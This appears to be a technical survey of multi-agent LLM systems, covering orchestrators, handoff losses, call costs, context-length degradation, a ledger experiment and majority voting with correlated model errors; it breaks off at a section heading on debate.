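# Multi-agent LLM systems and tool governance: when added agents help and when they add unreliability

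## Agents, tools and the ways of combining them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. On its own, it can describe how to correct a company's accounts but cannot open them. Developers enable it to act by connecting it to tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a company database, and running it in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A model running in such a loop is an agent. A multi-agent system puts two or more agents on one task, each with its own history of what it has read and done, and passes on or combines their outputs.

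Developers build multi-agent systems for programming, research and customer support, among other things. Whether the extra agents are worth adding is disputed. *Multi-agent*, a guide from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, opens by cautioning that one agent with well-chosen tools and a good prompt will often do about as well. Each added agent also brings messages that can go wrong and access that somebody has to limit and track.

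### One agent and its loop

Suppose a firm's bank account shows a receipt of €4,870, and no open invoice in the ledger has that amount. Someone asks an agent to reconcile the account with the ledger. The agent has three tools: one searches the invoices, one fetches the details of a bank transaction, and one posts entries to the ledger.

The run begins with a context, the text the model can read when it makes its next choice. At first it holds the instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the request. Engineers measure the context in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names the invoice search and gives a range of amounts.

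When a model calls a tool, the application runs it, not the model. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes this process in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application executes code with the arguments from that call, then sends the output back to the model, and the model returns either a final answer or more tool calls.

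In the ledger case, the search returns invoice 2291, for €4,900. The model's next tool call fetches the bank details, which show a €30 bank fee deducted from the payment. A third call posts an entry that clears the invoice, with €4,870 going to cash and €30 to bank charges. The ledger software confirms the posting, the model writes a short report with no tool call in it, and the loop ends. The job takes four model calls and three tool calls.

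Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $\alpha_t$ on the basis of its history $h_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the history becomes

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new pair goes on the end. Everything stays in the history until it outgrows the context window, at which point the software truncates it.

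The model rereads the accumulated history at every step, so the input tokens add up. If the first context has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, four calls read 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500 tokens, or 11,000 in all. Tool definitions also take up context, even when the model never calls the tools, and count towards both the token limit and the bill. OpenAI's soft suggestion is to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

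### Orchestrators, subagents and handoffs

The firm could also split the job among several agents. One agent, the orchestrator, then receives the request and starts two subagents, one to search the bank records and the other to search the invoices. An ordinary program can also be the orchestrator if it assigns the subtasks and combines the results. Each subagent runs its own loop in its own context. The bank subagent may read several pages of statements, but the orchestrator receives only the subagent's message, which may be a single sentence. Passing work from one agent to another through a message or summary is called a handoff.

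Subagents are useful because they keep the orchestrator's context short. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes how the company's programming product, Claude Code, uses them. The main agent writes code itself and dispatches subagents to search a large codebase and return distilled findings. But a distilled finding can omit a detail the orchestrator needs. If the bank subagent reports "receipt of €4,870" and leaves out the fee, the orchestrator may well record the missing €30 as a customer's underpayment. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

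Designs differ in how much the orchestrator does itself. *AOrchestra* (2026) presents a system that describes every agent by its instruction, context, tools and underlying model. The orchestrator never acts on the outside world. It has two tools, Delegate and Finish. When it delegates, it fills in all four parts of the subagent's description, so the subagent sees only the context the orchestrator chose for it.

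Usage of "handoff" varies too. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when control moves to a specialist agent, which then answers the user directly. It uses "agents as tools" when a manager calls specialists but remains responsible for the reply. The broader sense of "handoff", which covers both arrangements, is more useful for comparing systems because a summary can omit the bank fee in either one.

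### Five arrangements and what they cost

Most comparisons of single and multiple agents use some version of five arrangements, which Kim and colleagues define by which agents may send messages to each other. A single-agent system has no other agents to message. Independent agents work in isolation and send their outputs to a collector. Centralized agents communicate only with an orchestrator, over one or more rounds. Decentralized agents exchange messages with each other in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus. A hybrid system has an orchestrator and also allows some messages between peers.

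The number of model calls depends on how the agents are arranged. Let $k$ be the number of steps an agent takes (per round, if there are rounds), $n$ the number of agents that do the work, $r$ the number of rounds and $p$ the number of extra rounds of peer messages. Kim and colleagues give only orders of growth, so the table sets every coefficient in their formulas to one. It then applies the formulas to agents that each need four steps, like the one in the ledger example.

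| Arrangement | Messages pass between | Model calls | With $k=4$, $n=3$, $r=2$, $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | nobody | $k$ | 4 |
| Independent | each agent and a collector | $nk + 1$ | 13 |
| Decentralized | all agents | $rnk + 1$ | 25 |
| Centralized | the orchestrator and each agent | $rnk + r$ | 26 |
| Hybrid | the orchestrator and each agent, and some peers | $rnk + r + p$ | 27 |

The count in the last row is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, the hybrid count grows as $(r+p)nk$, which would make 36 calls in the example. The correct count depends on whether a peer round adds one call or a full round of work by every agent.

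The number of calls can differ even more between systems in real settings. Kim and colleagues allowed a single agent at most 10 iterations. Their centralized system had three subagents and ran for up to five rounds, with up to three iterations per subagent per round, for a maximum of 45 subagent calls plus five by the orchestrator. Their decentralized system could make 27 calls before any final aggregation. They also report matching the maximum total iterations between single-agent and multi-agent systems, which is hard to reconcile with these caps.

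When a study claims a matched budget, meaning that both systems got the same amount of some resource, the choice of resource can affect which system is favoured, because the one that makes fewer calls may process more tokens. LangChain gives the example of a request to compare three programming languages, each with about 2,000 tokens of documentation. One agent that loads all the documentation needs three calls but processes about 15,000 tokens, because it rereads the documentation on later calls. A router that sends each language to a separate agent needs five calls but only about 9,000 tokens.

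The five labels omit many design details. "Independent", for example, does not specify how the collector treats the agents' answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the collector joined the outputs together without voting or comparison, to isolate the effect of working in parallel. In *ORCH* (2026), three agents built on models from different providers analyse a question separately, and a dedicated merger consolidates their analyses into one decision. The agents work separately in both systems, but a poor result for plain joining is weak evidence against merging. Some systems fit none of the five labels well. In what Anthropic calls the shared-state pattern, agents read from and write to a common store, with no coordinator and no direct messages between them.

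### Hard cases at the boundary

What makes two agents two is that they have separate histories. The test sounds simple, but studies do not apply it uniformly.

When an agent rereads its draft entry for mistakes before posting it, Kim and colleagues still count it as a single-agent system, because the criticism takes place within the same loop and history. Asking the same model to check its work in the same conversation adds a step but not an agent. Anthropic treats a generator and a verifier as the simplest multi-agent pattern. The two positions are compatible if the verifier starts with a fresh context and sees only the draft and the records. Without the reasoning behind the draft, the verifier may be less biased toward the original answer, but it also lacks information about the bank fee.

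A subagent that another agent uses as a tool is harder to spot, because the orchestrator sends a request and receives a result, as it would with any other tool. The difference is that a second model with its own loop handles the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to use a tool for deterministic, single-step operations, such as looking up invoice 2291, and a subagent for work that needs its own reasoning, such as working out why a receipt matches no invoice. A system with such a subagent is a multi-agent system even if its main trace, the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and results, shows only one agent. Anyone who counts model calls from that trace alone will miss part of the cost.

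A fixed pipeline might use one prompt to extract the amounts, a second to propose a match and a third to write the entry. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow, because code written in advance determines the path, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. By that definition, the pipeline contains no agents. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) uses "multi-agent" more broadly, for any combination of two or more LLMs on one task, typically with roles such as generation, refinement and validation. The narrower usage seems better for questions about runaway loops and permissions, since a pipeline of three prompts stops after the third. But a good part of the published evidence on "multi-agent" systems concerns pipelines, and those results may not apply to agents that choose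 their own next step.

### Why add an agent

Developers add agents to divide a task, repeat it or check the result. Anthropic calls these patterns "sectioning" (independent subtasks run in parallel), "voting" (several attempts at the same task) and "evaluator-optimizer" (a loop in which one model call produces a response and another criticises it).

Dividing a job and repeating it rest on different assumptions. Dividing the ledger job between a bank subagent and an invoice subagent helps if each can do its part without knowing much about the other's, and if the handoffs give the orchestrator the information it needs. When the job is repeated, three agents each attempt the whole reconciliation and the system takes the most common answer. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. If all three misread the bank's fee code in the same way, the system accepts the wrong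 answer. A developer can also use repetition without full agents by independently sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common, a method known as self-consistency.

Checking depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce, and on someone having defined "good". Anthropic reports that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. In accounting, some criteria are explicit enough for ordinary software to check without a model, such as whether debits equal credits.

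The reasons developers give only partly match these. LangChain lists context management, parallel work and distributed development. The first two are forms of division. The third means that separate teams of people can maintain separate agents, which may be a sound reason to split a system even if the split doesn't improve accuracy.

### Three questions about control

An accurate agent can still do damage, so it helps to consider separately when a run stops, what it is allowed to access or change, and what record it leaves.

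A stopping rule determines when an agent's loop ends. In the ledger example, the loop ended when the model replied without a tool call, and developers commonly add a cap on the number of iterations. With several agents, the run can continue after one agent finishes its turn. In the software behind *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), an agent that finishes its turn returns to its event queue and starts working again when a new message arrives there.

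Permissions determine what an agent can access. A subagent that reads bank statements does not need to post accounting entries, so a designer following the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent only the access its current task requires, would withhold the posting tool. The designer could also add an approval gate, so that an entry is posted only after an accountant approves it. Both measures are possible because outside software, not the model, carries out the tool calls.

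A trace helps a developer find out why a run went wrong. An audit log has the stricter purpose of letting someone else reconstruct what happened, and it sits outside the agent's control. Even a complete log doesn't prevent an agent from running all night within its permissions, or from posting a wrong entry before it stops. Permissions, stopping and logging all take more work with more agents. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent where they can, partly because splitting the work early creates more traces and more points that need approval.

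### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues that a message derived from a context cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context itself. The usual weakness of such arguments is that they assume an ideal reader that makes full use of all the information it is given. Controlled experiments test actual models, but often on few tasks and with models that developers soon replace. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration on two of their six benchmarks. On one of those two, GPT-5 working alone solved 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 85%.

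Records of failed runs show how systems break, which a success rate does not. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, or whether a single agent would have failed on the same task. Companies that run multi-agent systems see real use at scale, but they choose what to publish, rarely run a proper comparison, and some sell the tokens that extra agents use. Incidents show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, but nobody knows how many go unreported. Tests of controls cover only the attacks that the testers thought of. Laws and standards set out what developers must do or record, but they aren't evidence that the required measures work.

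## Theory of dividing a task: long contexts against lossy handoffs

When several agents divide a task, each reads a shorter context than a single agent would, but every handoff can lose information. Theorists disagree about which effect is larger. Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that one agent with the full context should do at least as well as several that exchange summaries. Bohan Tang and colleagues prove in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that the relative advantage of several agents grows without limit as a task gets longer. Both conclusions follow from their premises, so the two papers must start from different assumptions.

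### Why a summary cannot add information

Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context that a single agent has, and $M$ the messages that pass between agents in a multi-agent system. Tran and Kiela's first premise is that the messages are a function of the context, $M = g(C)$, perhaps with some randomness in the wording. Anyone who already knows $C$ therefore learns nothing more about $Y$ from reading $M$. Probability theorists write this as a chain, $Y \leftrightarrow C \leftrightarrow M$, and for any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

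$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much learning $C$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Processing data can preserve or destroy information about the answer, but cannot create it.

Suppose the bank receipt that came in €30 short has four explanations that are equally likely at first: a bank fee, a currency conversion by the bank, a discount that the customer took, or a plain underpayment. Identifying the right one takes two bits of information, which the full records provide. If a subagent reads them and reports only that the bank caused the difference, it passes on one bit. The orchestrator must then guess between a fee and a conversion, and will be wrong half the time.

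Suppose an agent uses some rule to pick an answer from the message. An agent with the full context could write the same message for itself and apply the same rule, and it would be right exactly as often. It may also have a better rule available. So the lowest error achievable from the context is no higher than the lowest error achievable from the message.

This derivation compares the best possible use of $C$ with the best possible use of $M$, regardless of how many tokens each would take. Tran and Kiela match token budgets only in their question-answering experiments, where the single agent generally did at least as well as the multi-agent systems.

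In practice, the premise of perfect context use fails because a language model may overlook a line in the middle of a long bank statement. Tran and Kiela allow for this by writing $\tilde C_\alpha$ for the context as the agent effectively uses it, where $\alpha$ is the degree of degradation. The inequality guarantees that $C$ holds at least as much information as the messages, but not that $\tilde C_\alpha$ does. The messages may hold more usable information if the subagents read short pieces well and the single agent reads the whole context badly. When Tran and Kiela replaced tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent did better at 30% replacement and a chain of agents did better at 70%.

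### New information, and information lost on the way

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a related result for whole networks of agents. If no new signal enters from outside, no network can beat one ideal decision-maker with the same information.

The condition about outside signals matters for agents with tools, because a search result is not a function of the context the agents started with. If the invoice subagent can open a database that the lone agent cannot reach, its message may contain new information, and the inequality no longer applies. The guarantee returns if a developer gives the lone agent access to the same database, so the gain comes from the tool.

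Ao and colleagues illustrate this with 200 invented entities, which could not have appeared in any language model's training data. A single agent answered 24.3% of four-choice questions about them correctly, which is about chance, and 82.7% with a lookup tool. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, outside sources did not visibly improve accuracy. One agent without any source scored 90.7%, while two specialists scored 89.8%, whether they had different sources or both had Wikipedia.

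They also measure what a handoff loses. If $W$ is everything the sending agent had, the loss is $I(Y;W \mid M)$, the information about the answer that was in $W$ but not in the message. This formula applies when predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. The loss is one bit in the bank example. Losses add up along a chain of agents.

Their relay experiment is an extreme case. On 200 MMLU questions, gpt-4.1-mini scored 90.7% alone, 41.2% as a chain of two agents, 43.5% as a chain of three and 22.5% as a chain of five, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The design is harsh because the first agent must analyse the question without answering it, and the later agents never see the question. The first agent also isn't told to repeat the lettered options, so the last agent may have to pick a letter without knowing what each one stands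 for. An orchestrator normally keeps the original request, so these figures are a poor guide to losses in ordinary systems.

The form of the message also affected the score. On 50 of the questions, a three-agent chain scored 58.1% when the agents passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on four probabilities, one for each option. The form probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because an agent that states probabilities has in effect already answered the question.

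### A proof that favours several agents

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reconstruct Tang and colleagues' argument as follows. An agent gets each step of a task right with probability $\sigma$, so a single agent completes a task of $d$ steps with probability $\sigma^d$. In the multi-agent system, $N$ agents answer every step independently. If at least one of them is right, a selector picks the right answer with probability $r$. The system then completes the task with probability

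$$\left[r\left(1-(1-\sigma)^N\right)\right]^d$$

If the expression in square brackets is larger than $\sigma$, the ratio of the multi-agent system's completion rate to the single agent's grows with every step. With $\sigma = 0.9$, three agents and $r = 0.98$, the single agent completes 35% of ten-step tasks and the three agents complete 81%. At fifty steps, the rates are 0.5% and 35%, so the ratio rises from about 2 to about 67.

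The comparison gives the three agents more calls, 150 over fifty steps against the single agent's 50, before counting the selector. A single agent that sampled three answers at every step would get the same benefit under the formula. The proof also leaves out both effects that matter for dividing a task, since the single agent is as accurate at step fifty as at step one and there are no handoffs. As Anchan and Sen point out, the result is therefore about repeating work, and it depends on the agents' errors being independent, an assumption to examine under the theory of voting.

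### Does accuracy fall as the context grows?

Neither the proof for one agent nor the proof for several accounts for a single agent losing accuracy as its history grows. Anchan and Sen review several 2025 studies that found this loss. Modarressi and colleagues found that eleven of thirteen models fell below half their short-context score at 32,000 tokens, and that GPT-4o dropped from 99.3 to 69.7. Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the input got longer, even when the model had located the relevant passage. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell over the course of long tasks, partly because mistakes already in the context made further mistakes more likely. Hong and colleagues found a decline across eighteen models, though it was uneven across tasks.

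Newer models have since replaced many of these, and the decline may be gentler in current ones. In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of using several agents shrank as models improved. They note that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had become better at long-context reasoning, but also at retaining information and using tools, so the shrinking benefit can't be attributed to long-context reasoning alone.

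The measured effect of a long context also depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave gpt-oss-20b, a small model they ran on their own hardware, the same 100 arithmetic problems at five context lengths, padding the context with irrelevant prose and sampling two answers to each problem at each length. The model got the number wrong in 5.5% of answers at about 100 tokens and in 6.0% at about 63,000, which is no detectable change. But the instructions at the top of the context also asked for a final line in a set format, and the share of answers without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. Of the 51 answers that lacked it at the longest length, 47 had the right number.

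Software that requires the set format would reject all 51. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question, which would take far less compute than adding agents, would fix much of this, but they did not test it.

### A calculation with both costs

Anchan and Sen combine the two effects in one calculation. A task is a chain of $L$ steps and succeeds only if every step does. Each step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$, where $c$ is the number of tokens in the context. Because the chances of success multiply, it is easier to work with logarithms, which add:

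$$g(c) = -\ln(1-\varepsilon(c))$$

This is the log-loss of a step. It is close to the failure rate when that rate is small. If the log-losses of a whole run sum to $G$, the run succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$.

A single agent starts with $c_0$ tokens and gains $k$ at every step, so its total is

$$G_{\text{one}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt)$$

Now let a new agent take over after every step. Each agent after the first reads the task statement, a summary of $s$ tokens and its own step, and pays a handoff cost $h$ for whatever the summary leaves out:

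$$G_{\text{many}} = g(c_0+k) + (L-1)\left[g(c_0+s+k) + h\right]$$

If accuracy does not depend on the length of the context, $g$ is constant and each handoff adds $h$, so the single agent never does worse, however long the task. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion from the same premise.

Suppose instead that $g$ rises in a straight line, by $\lambda$ for each extra token. At step $t$ the single agent carries $k(t-1) - s$ more tokens than a fresh agent would. Adding up the cost of those tokens from step 2 onwards and subtracting the handoffs gives

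$$G_{\text{one}} - G_{\text{many}} = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

The fresh agents do better when this is positive, which happens when $L > 2(h+\lambda s)/(\lambda k)$. A steeper decline or more text per step lowers this threshold, while a larger handoff penalty or longer summaries raise it.

Anchan and Sen apply this to a ledger with one transaction per step. They assume $g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c$, 1,000 starting tokens, 400 more per transaction, 300-token summaries and $h = 0.02$. They chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them. The threshold is then $2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5$, so agents that each handle one transaction overtake the lone agent at 22 transactions. The table gives the chance of a faultless ledger, calculated from their formulas and these assumed values.

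| Transactions | One agent | A new agent for each transaction | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

For 50 transactions, the single agent's log-losses sum to 2.90. Giving each agent one transaction reduces the total to 1.50, of which 0.98 comes from the 49 handoffs. Giving each agent five transactions requires only nine handoffs and reduces the total to 0.90.

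With $m$ steps per agent, the loss per step is $h/m$ from handoffs and roughly $\lambda k m/2$ from the growing context. On a long task, the sum is smallest at $m = \sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is about 4.5 for this ledger. A developer who splits a job as finely as possible therefore adds handoffs that barely reduce the loss from long contexts.

Dividing a task among agents can help even if accuracy stops falling as the context grows. Anchan and Sen give an example in which the failure rate levels off and one handoff adds more risk of failure than a fresh context can ever remove from a single step. Agents that handle one step each never outperform a single agent in this example, but agents that handle two steps each need only one handoff for every two steps and first outperform it at depth 26.

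The most doubtful assumption is that steps fail independently. Failures probably cluster, with some ledgers hard throughout and others easy. A single agent would then finish more ledgers than the formula predicts, because the formula applies an average failure rate to every ledger and so underestimates the agent's chances on the easy ones. Dividing the task also doesn't help a model that already fails often on short contexts.

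### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the calculation with measured costs on artificial ledgers. Each ledger opens with a balance of 50,000, and the language model must report the exact balance after every transaction. Some entries depend on earlier ones. A release, for instance, returns the money from a hold placed three to twelve steps earlier but gives only the hold's number, so the model must get the amount from the earlier context or from a handoff note. Filler text brings each transaction to about 400 tokens.

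They again used gpt-oss-20b, with at most 512 tokens of output per step. The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the divided system, a new agent took over every five transactions, starting from a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three depths: 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

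The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. The rise was far steeper than in the padding test, presumably because here the model needed the earlier text.

To measure the handoff penalty, Anchan and Sen took another 100 ledgers, ran twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. Steps failed 2.0% of the time from the note and 5.2% with the full history, because the note made the context shorter. After correcting for length, they estimated the handoff penalty at 0.036. The 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data do not establish that a handoff did any harm.

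These measurements put the crossover at a depth of 10, with a range of 6 to 27. The next table compares predicted and observed success. The first four columns of results exclude percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

| Depth | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, divided |
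|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The divided system did better than the single agent at every depth, and its success rate came within nine percentage points of the prediction. That is a good result for so simple a formula, but only the divided system's rates really test it, because the single agent's predicted rates come from the same runs they are compared with. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete.

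The two systems had the same token limit for each step but used different numbers of tokens overall. At depth 20, the divided system generated about twice as many as the single agent, mostly in its notes. At depth 100, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much, some two million tokens per ledger. It also hit the output limit in 5.1% of calls, against 0.13% for the divided system. When Anchan and Sen dropped the ledgers in which either system had hit the limit, the divided system still led at every depth, although only 12 ledgers remained at depth 100.

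The experiment covers one small model and one task. All three depths tested lie beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test the formula's prediction that a single agent does better at shallower depths. The experimenters fixed the split at five transactions in advance, so the result does not show how well an orchestrator would divide a job whose steps are not known beforehand.

### Compacting one agent's context

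A single agent can also shorten its context through compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of the agent's history with a summary and the agent carries on from there. Compaction has a handoff cost too, because the summary can drop the bank fee just as a subagent's message can. The two remedies are identical in Anchan and Sen's formulas, so an agent that compacts its history after every fifth transaction has the same 41% chance of completing the 50-transaction ledger as a series of ten agents. Their experiment also supports compaction about as much as it supports adding agents, because the same language model did the same job throughout and only its history was reset.

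This also applies to tasks with many separate parts rather than many successive steps, such as reconciling the accounts of twenty customers. One agent that works through all twenty in a single context keeps every earlier customer's records in that context. Using a separate agent for each customer avoids this, but so does having one agent clear its context between customers. Separate agents still have an advantage in speed because they can work at the same time, and that may be reason enough to use them.

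Both remedies depend heavily on the summary. Anchan and Sen show that a developer should lengthen it until the information saved by one more token is worth no more than the cost of reading that token. They estimated that the handoff cost fell from 0.036 to 0.015 when the average summary grew from 183 to 255 tokens. Their estimated slope implies that reading the extra 72 tokens over five steps would add only about 0.003. The longer summary therefore looks better, but the uncertainty in those estimates is much larger than the difference between them.

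Even a small loss at each handoff can make a very long task likely to fail. With a handoff after every step, the chance of success is at most $e^{-(L-1)h}$, so an even chance of finishing a million steps requires a handoff loss $h$ below 0.0000007. Anchan and Sen describe how Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of that length without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs. Each agent passed on the position of every disk, and voting at each step reduced the agents' own errors. Few business tasks have a state this easy to write out in full, but a ledger's balance and list of open items come fairly close.

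## Theory of repeating a task: voting, shared errors and debate

Tang and colleagues prove that the advantage of using several agents grows as tasks get longer, but their proof assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. The classic argument for majority voting depends on the same assumption. How much a developer gains by repeating a task depends largely on how independent language models' mistakes are.

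### The jury theorem

The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a modern statement, in which an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and votes independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

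Suppose five agents each judge whether invoice 2291 matches the bank receipt, and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.058$$

Voting has cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the agent-software company Lyzr, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that five agents with a 5% error rate would together be wrong about 0.1% of the time. It treats the agents' errors as independent because each call gets a different random seed and sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Different seeds make the random part of each answer independent, but they don't change what the model has learned.

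With more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that a large enough group will almost always pick the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other single answer. For example, if 40% of answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over three wrong options, the right answer leads each wrong one by 20 percentage points. The simplest form of their guarantee needs more than 100 agents in this case, although they also derive a sharper one for small groups. When the most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it.

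### When agents share their mistakes

Now suppose that on 30% of items all five agents share a single draw, so that they are either all right or all wrong. They still vote independently on the other 70%. The majority's error rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.058 = 0.10$$

Adding agents can shrink the second term, but the first stays at 6% however many agents vote. Anchan and Sen use the same kind of example to derive a lower bound on the error rate of repeated sampling.

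| Agents | Wrong majority, independent votes | Wrong majority, 30% of items shared | Effective votes when 30% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 2.3 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 2.9 |
| No limit | 0% | 6% | 3.3 |

The last column comes from the variance of the vote. In this example, the correlation $\rho$ between any two agents' errors is 0.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the share of $n$ equally accurate agents that are right has variance

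$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

where $p$ is the chance that one agent is right. This equals the variance of $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent votes, a quantity that *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses as an effective team size. It is only a rough guide to accuracy. Three independent votes would be wrong 10.4% of the time, while an unlimited number of these partly dependent agents, worth 3.3 votes by the formula, would be wrong 6% of the time.

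This theory predates language models. Anchan and Sen acknowledge that Ladha had already worked out the jury theorem for correlated votes in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*.

Shared errors matter most when a developer samples one model several times. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time overall. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every question, voting over many samples removes nearly all its errors. If it always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, voting over a thousand samples will not fix those errors. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer has to sample the same questions repeatedly to tell them apart.

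### How often models make the same mistakes

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured error correlations using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models judged whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples hardly helped. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Both figures exclude pairs in which a model approved or rejected nearly everything, because the correlation cannot be estimated for them.

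A latent correlation describes hidden scores that, in the statistical model, determine whether each agent gets an item right. It is larger than the correlation between the errors themselves. For agents that are wrong 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 works out at about 0.37 between their errors. If every pair has the same latent correlation $\rho$, Li and Hai show that the error rate of an unlimited majority is

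$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, this gives about 14%, so even an endless supply of different models would remove less than a third of the errors. Over most of the range of correlations they measured between families, the floor runs from about 4% to 18%. Using different models therefore helps more than resampling one, by an amount that depends heavily on which models a developer combines.

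Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers judged which of two answers was better on the standard test RewardBench. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. These judges were more accurate than openly available ones, but their remaining errors were more correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random.

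The 60% figure is narrower than the correlations because it covers only cases where both models fail. It measures how often they then choose the same wrong answer, not how often they fail together. Both rates affect a vote. A minority of right answers can still win if the wrong answers are spread over several options, but not if they all fall on one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the combined effect in terms of the jury theorem. Its panel of nine judges from seven model families carried the information of roughly two independent votes, and its majority was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voting would have been.

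Even the error correlations between every pair of agents do not determine how well a group will perform. If three agents are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measures how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. No vote can get these questions right, because a vote can only select an answer that some agent gave. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

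Votes often fall well short of the limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each weaker model's vote also counted as much as the best model's, so shared errors are probably only part of the reason the majority vote was less accurate than the best model.

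Majority voting is also not always the right rule. If a wrong ledger entry costs far more than a delayed one, a firm might post an entry only when all five agents approve it. If each agent independently approves 20% of bad entries, 0.03% of bad entries get through. If the agents share a draw on 30% of entries, 6% get through, about 200 times as many. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of approvals according to the costs of the two kinds of mistake still helped. It reduced their measure of loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50 when they assumed independence, and to 50.77 when they allowed for correlation.

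### What debate does to beliefs

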